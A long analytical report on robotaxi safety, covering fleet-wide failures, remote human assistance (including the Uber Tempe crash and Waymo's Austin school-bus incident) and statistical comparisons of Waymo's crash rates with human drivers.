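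In 2019, Skanda Vivek and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology calculated that if hackers stalled 20% of the cars in Manhattan at random during rush hour, traffic would stop completely. Stalling 10% would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. Today's robotaxi fleets make up a far smaller share of a city's traffic. But local harm takes far fewer cars than gridlock, since a single car delayed the ambulance in San Francisco by 40 minutes.

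An extortionist would also have leverage. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, so assuming an average fare of $20, a day off the road would cost the company about $1.4 million in fares.

### Repairing every car at once

Sharing software also makes a fleet easier to repair. Waymo could update its whole fleet after the blackout, whereas a human driver who learns to handle dark traffic lights improves only their own driving. An operator can also pause all its cars or roll them back to the previous version of the software. But these measures take time and depend on some of the same equipment that may have failed.

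In San Francisco, reports of incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, because stuck cars still blocked the streets and the others had to get through dark junctions to reach a depot. Similarly, when the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes in July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

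A car can avoid part of this problem by storing both the old and new versions of its software. It starts the new version while parked and switches back automatically if the start-up checks fail. If a fault appears only on the road, the operator must still decide what to do, and may have to park the cars if the older version has known security flaws.

Staged release limits how many cars a bad update reaches. The operator installs the new version on, say, 1% of its cars, watches them for a week, then expands to 10% and eventually to all of them. In a fleet of 4,000, the first 40 cars might drive 40,000 miles in that week. A fault that occurs once every 5,000 miles would show up about eight times, but one that occurs once every million miles would take 25 weeks on average to appear. A fault triggered only by a power blackout would not appear until a blackout happened.

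Waymo's school bus fault fits this pattern. Most of the fleet received the faulty software weeks after its release date, but evidently nobody found the problem in that time. Releasing updates in stages also delays urgent security fixes, and each car remains open to attack until it gets the fix.

Diversity means giving parts of the fleet different software, suppliers or networks, so that one fault cannot reach them all. If the 3,000 cars were split into three groups of 1,000, each with its own software and a fault that stopped the whole group on one day in 1,000, all three groups would stop together only once in a billion days, provided the faults were independent. However, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program in 1986 and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were independent, partly because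 programmers find the same things difficult. Three driving systems would also cost more to develop, and each would gain only a third of the fleet's experience. Using two mobile networks and separate server sites is cheaper, and would protect against a lost connection like the one suspected in Wuhan.

The most direct protection is a local fallback, which lets each car reach a safe place without outside help. A draft Chinese standard completed in June requires this when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). How well a fallback protects people depends largely on what counts as a safe place, because stopping in the middle lane of a ring road is also a fallback. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a system that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver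 would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4.

Programming the cars to cross without requesting confirmation would also be risky. If one unconfirmed crossing in 10,000 led to a crash, 7,000 such crossings would cause 0.7 crashes on average. A car that receives no answer within half a minute could instead turn into a quieter street and park, provided it sent the request before entering the junction and still has room to turn.

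## Does keeping a human in reserve make the system safer?

Human confirmations that Waymo had intended as a safeguard held up its cars during the San Francisco blackout. A human in reserve may supervise from the driver's seat, take over when the car alerts them, or respond to the car's queries from an office. People are much better at some of these jobs than at others.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

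In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a problem that engineers had already met in industrial plants and on flight decks. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks are often the hardest, and automation erodes the abilities people need to do them.

Manual skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for months may perform like a beginner. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that workers who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but somebody who has to step in suddenly hasn't had that time. The task is also harder than normal control because something has usually gone wrong by then.

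Bainbridge considered it impossible for a person to do a good job of watching for faults. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people start to miss things after about half an hour of watching something where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, as failures on the road often do, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. She thought engineers shouldn't build the system if they couldn't provide that response and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable.

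Studies of driver assistance suggest that her argument applies to cars. In 2020 IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study that followed 20 drivers for a month. Drivers whose cars had lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. In 2024 IIHS reported that 14 people who drove just over 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The cars judged attention mainly by the force on the steering wheel, so a warning doesn't prove that the driver was looking away. Both groups were small, but the drivers knew that researchers were recording them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

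Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it has rarely failed. It can cancel out improvements in the system. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its alert driver misses one mistake in 1,000. That gives one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 miles. Now suppose engineers make the car 100 times better, with a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, but the driver has stopped paying much attention and misses one in five. Uncorrected mistakes now happen every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

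### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's developmental automated driving system had been driving for about 19 minutes while Uber employee Rafaela Vasquez supervised from the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

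The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because the alarm might be false and the operator could take control if it wasn't. After that second, the car still wouldn't brake hard if braking could soften the crash but not prevent it.

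Vasquez was looking down at the time. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards where she kept her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Bainbridge also observed that people stop monitoring a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time. That fits this case better than her half-hour limit, because Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and on this trip the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes.

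Uber had also removed other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in its test cars from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings.

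The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects that the investigators blamed the supervisor even though they recognised that anyone supervising such a route would inevitably lose vigilance. Streaming a show is a choice, not just a lapse, so his objection doesn't clear Vasquez. But blaming Vasquez does little to prevent another crash, because another operator would have faced the same monotony.

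After the crash, Uber made its system less dependent on one person's alertness. It put a second operator back in the car, installed a camera system that raises an alarm when the driver looks away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

Vasquez, the operator, pleaded guilty in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, and prosecutors declined to charge Uber, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*. Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's employee messaging app while the show played on another phone.

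### How a jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Florida found the manufacturer partly to blame for a similar lapse. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

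In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, objects that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit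 the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million.

If the verdict stands, a manufacturer can't escape liability just because the driver had agreed to pay attention. Electrek, an electric-car news site, considers it important that jurors saw Tesla's internal evidence and could weigh how the company had marketed Autopilot. Drivers are more likely to stop watching the road when a company encourages them to trust the system.

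### Taking over on request

A Level 3 car alerts the driver to trouble rather than relying on the driver to notice it. Mercedes' Drive Pilot gives the driver about ten seconds to take over, during which a car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 167 metres.

Most people seem able to take over within ten seconds. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People holding a phone or tablet took longer, and people who had already practised a takeover were faster. However, many of those studies put drivers in an emergency, which makes them grab the wheel quickly. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports times of about 2 to 26 seconds for 26 drivers in a simulator who were told to take over when they felt ready. Ten seconds would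 have been too short for the slowest of them.

A driver who has taken the wheel may also not drive well at first. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a simulator study at the University of Leeds, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. This matches Bainbridge's point that operators need time to rebuild their picture of the process.

These results come from simulators, and there is little evidence from real traffic because so few Level 3 cars are on the road. Still, the design is safer than constant supervision because the driver doesn't have to stay vigilant and the car brakes to a halt if the driver doesn't respond. The halt provides most of the protection, and a driver who responds mainly keeps the car from stopping on the motorway.

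A car can ask the driver to take over only if it detects that it needs help. In Tempe, the software misjudged Herzberg for more than four seconds before it recognised an emergency. A takeover request at that point would have given the driver 1.2 seconds to respond. Level 3 therefore works well for limits that the car can measure, such as rain, speed or the end of a mapped road, and poorly for functional insufficiencies that it doesn't detect.

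### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

A robotaxi has no driver to alert, but it can consult a remote worker. One such consultation went wrong in Austin on 12 January 2026, during an incident that followed Waymo's school bus recall. The NTSB has published a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed, and then a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

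The car's software did well at first, because it stopped when several people didn't. It also signaled uncertainty while the car was stationary and could safely have waited. The worker then gave a wrong answer that led to a violation. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the worker made the mistake.

Waymo's last safeguard is that the car can reject advice. In its letter to Senator Markey, the company described a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. In Austin, the car had no such clear evidence of its own because its software could not interpret the bus's signals with confidence.

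This can defeat the safeguard. Suppose the car estimates a 60% chance that the signals are active, and its software assumes that remote workers are right 99 times in 100. If a worker answers "No", the chance falls to about 1.5%, and a car instructed to wait whenever the chance is above 10% would drive on. If the software assumed that workers were right only nine times in ten, the chance would fall to about 14% and the car would wait. So whether the car can reject an answer depends on how reliable its designers believe the workers are.

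### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* presents the findings, including where the remote workers are and how long a signal takes to travel between them and the cars.

| Company | Where remote workers are | Typical one-way delay |
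|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms (500 ms at worst) |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo was the only company with workers abroad. Its workers in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo had about 70 workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and contact with the police. The other companies did not give comparable numbers, though May Mobility described its team as relatively small.

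Shifts and training vary between companies. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day or night shifts for the people who assist Aurora's driverless lorries. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, and Tesla's workers typically spend 7.5 hours in their seats. Motional trains its workers for about 60 days. May Mobility's trainees start with simulations and then assist real vehicles under supervision, first on private roads and later on public ones.

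Markey's office treats delay and foreign licences as serious risks. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Delay matters much less when a worker only answers questions, because the worker takes seconds to read the scene anyway. It matters more for Tesla, whose workers may drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla did not disclose its delay, but said that its system checks the connection quality before a worker can start, and that the car must be stationary at that point.

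Neither risk explains the Austin incident very well. The worker was in Michigan, so the rule for Waymo's overseas staff didn't apply. The car had stopped and then drove on while the stop arms were still out, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered.

The most important omission is how often the cars need help, which every company refused to disclose. May Mobility objected that companies count requests differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its software drives, because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. Motional gave a partial figure. About 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, and about 6% do now. This suggests that its cars handle these obstacles better, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request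 grew.

Waymo's public numbers allow only a loose estimate of how often remote workers help its cars. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour across the fleet. If each answer took 30 seconds and all 70 workers answered without a pause, they could give 8,400 answers an hour, or about one for every three miles of driving. The true rate must be lower, because workers take breaks and do other tasks, but it could be one answer every ten miles or every thousand.

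### Does the car stay in control?

The companies reply that remote workers only advise. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison between its remote workers and aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers monitor a flight throughout while Waymo's workers respond only to specific requests. Aurora wrote that its lorries should stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional said remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars.

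Phil Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, considers Waymo's description a play on words and argues that robotaxis do have remote drivers. The description is accurate about who steers and brakes, but in Austin a one-word answer decided whether the car moved, and a person with that much influence is doing part of a driver's job.

The German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, including a site inspection over several days. It found that the programme followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, according to EVMagz. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but the consortium is an industry group, and Aurora says it led the work on the definitions in that guidance. The audit also came before the Austin incident, and following good procedures doesn't show how often workers answer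 correctly. Waymo could measure that by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the live requests its workers receive.

Remote assistance avoids one of the problems Bainbridge described. The workers answer questions all day, so they get plenty of practice and don't have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. But it worsens another problem, the time a person needs to understand the situation. Plant workers took 15 minutes or more to build up a picture of the process, whereas a remote worker may have a few seconds to understand a street they have never seen.

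### When a second judgement adds protection

A person adds independent protection when they can notice something the car has missed, have time to act, and fail for different reasons than the car does. Remote workers meet these conditions best when a stationary car needs general knowledge, such as what a road worker's wave means. They add less protection when the car can't make out a school bus's stop arm in low sun, because they see images from the same cameras.

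The benefit also depends on what happens when the car and the worker disagree. Suppose each fails to recognise one active school bus signal in 100, and their mistakes are independent. If the car drives on only when both judge that the signals are off, it will wrongly pass one bus in 10,000. If it drives on when either judges that they are off, it will wrongly pass about one in 50. So if the car stops because it is unsure, and the worker's "No" is enough to send it on, the worker makes the car more dangerous than it would be alone.

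Keeping a human in reserve also makes the system less safe when engineers weaken other safeguards because a person is there, as Uber did when it limited automatic braking and relied on the operator to intervene. Remote assistance adds other risks. An attacker could exploit the connection to the vehicle, and a power outage can produce more requests for help than remote staff can handle.

For school buses, Waymo could keep a car waiting if a single worker answers "Yes," but release it after a "No" only if the car's own cameras also detect no active bus. This would cause more delays. If the car and the worker each mistook one parked bus in 20 for an active one, the car would wait needlessly behind about one parked bus in ten. Most of those waits would delay the drivers behind it by a minute or two, but a few could block an ambulance, so the car would still need a way to move aside without passing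 the bus.

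## How safe are self-driving cars, and how much driving would prove it?

A robotaxi fleet's crash record reflects its software, its sensors and the remote workers who assist its cars, because a crash counts no matter which of them caused it. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough data to compare its record with human driving. The data are strong evidence that its cars are in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets, but they are much weaker evidence about deaths and don't cover freeways or other companies.

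### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. By that comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 82% fewer that injured anyone, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

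Waymo publishes percentages and differences, which give approximate crash counts. Its cars were in about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024, and about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 437.

The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. In July 2026 in Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, throwing the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. Waymo had to report the crash, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Ignoring fault is reasonable as long as the human benchmark includes such crashes too, since human drivers also get hit by others.

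Waymo's advantage is largest in crashes that depend most on the car's own choices. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of the expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169, a much smaller improvement, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where its cars operate, and with official estimates of how far people drive there. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

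A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi's crash rate includes only its own miles, even when it collides with somebody else's car, so the matching human rate is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

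The researchers then adjust for location. If downtown streets have six injury crashes per million miles and suburban streets have two, people who do a quarter of their driving downtown will average three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of five.

Finally, the researchers adjust for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the researchers divide the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. They do not make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

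Waymo's benchmark can't account for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Driving late at night is riskier, so if Waymo does more of it than most people, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger than estimated.

### How much can three crashes show?

If serious crashes happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is m, the probability of exactly k crashes is

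e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

Waymo had three crashes where 58 were expected. The 95% interval for its underlying average runs from about 0.6 crashes, which would produce three or more 2.5% of the time, to 8.8, which would produce three or fewer 2.5% of the time. That range is 85% to 99% below the expected number, so luck can't plausibly explain the difference.

The way Waymo classifies crashes adds some uncertainty. It counts a crash as serious only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double the count, but the reduction would still be 90%.

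The count may well rise soon. In Los Angeles on 26 July, a car hit and seriously injured a pedestrian and then hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. In Phoenix on 16 November, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Because Waymo counts vehicles rather than crashes, the Phoenix crash could add two.

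The results for single cities are less reliable. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

### What the insurers' institute found

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, checked part of this record with a different method, using reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. It covered almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot, until NHTSA raised the property-damage threshold for reporting in June 2025.

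The same crash can appear in several reports. General Motors and Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes, for example, and companies often filed updates as separate records. The researchers reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that were off public roads, happened under human control or weren't really crashes, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

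They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, also excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

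Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher (4% in IIHS's press release), but that figure is based on only two crashes. Its interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate, so it is almost no evidence of whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers there.

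The researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report is subjective, but they counted every "maybe", which raised the robotaxis' crash count. The reports mentioned police involvement in only 68% of the crashes marked "yes", which suggests that the researchers' standard for a "yes" wasn't too strict.

The institute's data also provide a test of Waymo's benchmark. The table shows injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's figures run to June 2026, and the institute's human rates for each area cover the years from 2021 to 2024 when Waymo drove there.

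| Area | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | Human rate from IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | Not studied |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported injuries accounts for nearly all the gap between the two human rates. In San Francisco, the same correction raises 1.27 only to about 1.9, far below 6.71. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because the institute used the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive most.

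San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. Even compared with the institute's uncorrected human rates, Waymo's cars have 47% to 63% fewer injury crashes in the four cities. That comparison is biased against Waymo because the company has to report every injury it knows of, while many drivers report nothing.

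### Insurance claims

Insurance claims data avoid some of the problems with police reports, since an injured person or the owner of a damaged car has a financial reason to file a claim. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied liability claims together. According to Waymo's summary, the first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. A second study, over 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

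The second study also compared Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features than the average car on the road. The reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims also reflect fault, because insurers pay them mainly when their customer was responsible.

### Is the record too good to believe?

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies behind the company's figures, though scientific journals have published the method and anyone can download the data. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, said in January that he had not seen an "unbiased, transparent analysis". The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses his concern.

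It isn't fully independent, because Waymo wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. But Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction if there were no real reduction. A more realistic worry is that a company might describe a crash misleadingly, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its first reports. A misleading description would hide a car's bad behavior more easily than it would hide an injury.

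A better objection is that a robotaxi can be empty, with nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. A known or possible injury occurred in 6 of the 31 crashes with an empty car, compared with 15 of the 33 with an occupied one.

If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 39% more injury crashes. Applying that increase to Waymo's record to June 2026 would cut the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 75%. Crashes that set off airbags were also 82% rarer, which supports the finding of a large reduction because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

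Empty driving reduces the safety advantage of a robotaxi trip. If a robotaxi drives empty for half its miles, it drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger. Injury crashes would then be 64% rarer per passenger trip than in a private car, not 82%.

Unreported human crashes affect only the injury benchmark. Without a correction for them, that benchmark would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Adjusting for empty cars as well would lower that reduction to about 64%.

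The comparison fairly omits freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so it can't support a claim about freeway driving. Freeways are where Waymo's cars entered construction zones and where California has restricted them. The mix of remaining roads also differs. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. At least a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's were. Adjusting for location accounts for some of this difference, but probably not all.

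The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If such drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, the benchmark would fall from 58 to 29, and Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer.

### Does an average over many software versions mean anything?

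Waymo's total mileage covers many software releases, and a new release can be worse than the last. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that safety researchers normally pool data, since splitting it leaves too few crashes to analyse. It also says it evaluates each release before using it.

Waymo's successive updates allow a rough check. At the end of 2025, after just over 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That was 35 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 38. Six months later the total was still about 3, against an expected 58. So in the roughly 100 million miles between the updates, Waymo's cars apparently had no serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. For injury crashes, the same subtraction gives about 64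 against an expected 361, a reduction of 82%, the same as before.

Rounding and late police reports could change these counts slightly, but the counts show no sign that the newer software crashes more. They can't rule out a fault limited to rare situations. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, but the company knew of no collisions when they did, so that behaviour would not appear in any of these crash rates.

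### The New York comparison

Robotaxis mostly replace taxis and ride-hailing cars, so professional drivers may be a better benchmark than the public. In July 2026, the advocacy group Open Plans and a transport research programme at Hunter College tried to make this comparison for New York. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* put Waymo's national rate of crashes involving death or serious injury at one and a half times that of the city's for-hire fleet.

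Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reports that the comparison used 16 such crashes for the city's fleet and 3 for Waymo. Even if all the data had been right, three crashes are so few that Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the for-hire rate to more than four times that rate. Andrew Miller (2026) pointed out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one of the three crashes involved an empty Waymo waiting at a red light.

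The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. Neither the finding against Waymo nor the more favourable result, 67% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet, therefore still counts as evidence. The current summary of Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls Waymo's early record "encouraging" but still recommends a comparison with for-hire drivers. Waymo says no public data on those drivers' crashes and mileage cover enough kinds of crash to make one.

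### The fatal crashes

Waymo counts fatal crashes among its serious crashes but doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal ones. By January 2026, its driverless cars had been in two fatal crashes.

The first crash was on 19 January 2025 in San Francisco. A human-driven Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, killing a person in one of them and pushing that car into an empty Waymo. In the second, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was signalling a turn and yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist. Nobody blamed Waymo for either crash, according to City Journal.

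Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven at the time by the two fatal crashes involving its cars. That gives one fatal crash every 64 million miles, whereas American drivers cover about 80 million miles per death, Zipper reports. By the end of June, the same calculation gave 136 million miles per fatal crash, assuming there had been no third. (The count of serious crashes, which includes fatal ones, had not risen.) A measure that changes from worse than human to much better within six months, without any new fatal crashes, is too unstable to settle the question. Raifman agreed that Waymo hadn't driven enough for a clear conclusion.

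The two rates also count miles differently. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes the miles of both cars, while Raifman's includes only Waymo's. The IIHS data allow a better comparison. In the four urban areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while Waymo's cars were in two.

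A fleet expected to have six would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. That is encouraging for Waymo but not conclusive. Six may also be too high, because the human miles include fast roads, where crashes are more likely to be fatal and Waymo seldom drives.

### How many miles would be enough?

The rule for school bus encounters without a violation also works for miles without a death. If deaths occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5% after this distance:

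miles = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

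Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, but it can't use the rule because its cars have been in fatal crashes. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, because if 6.3 deaths were expected, two or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. The fleet would then need to drive a total of about 580 million miles without a third death. Excluding the two crashes because Waymo didn't cause them would be wrong unless the human rate also excluded every death for which the driver being counted was not to blame.

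The rule is more useful for serious injuries. Waymo's benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would be good evidence that a new release is better than the average driver. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so the whole fleet could cover that distance in less than a month. Restarting the mile count after each major update is therefore practical for serious injuries but not for deaths, for which the same test would take more than a year even if no one died.

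Showing that a fleet is better by a particular amount takes much longer. If the human death rate is h and the fleet's true rate is f, the required distance is

miles = f × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − f))²

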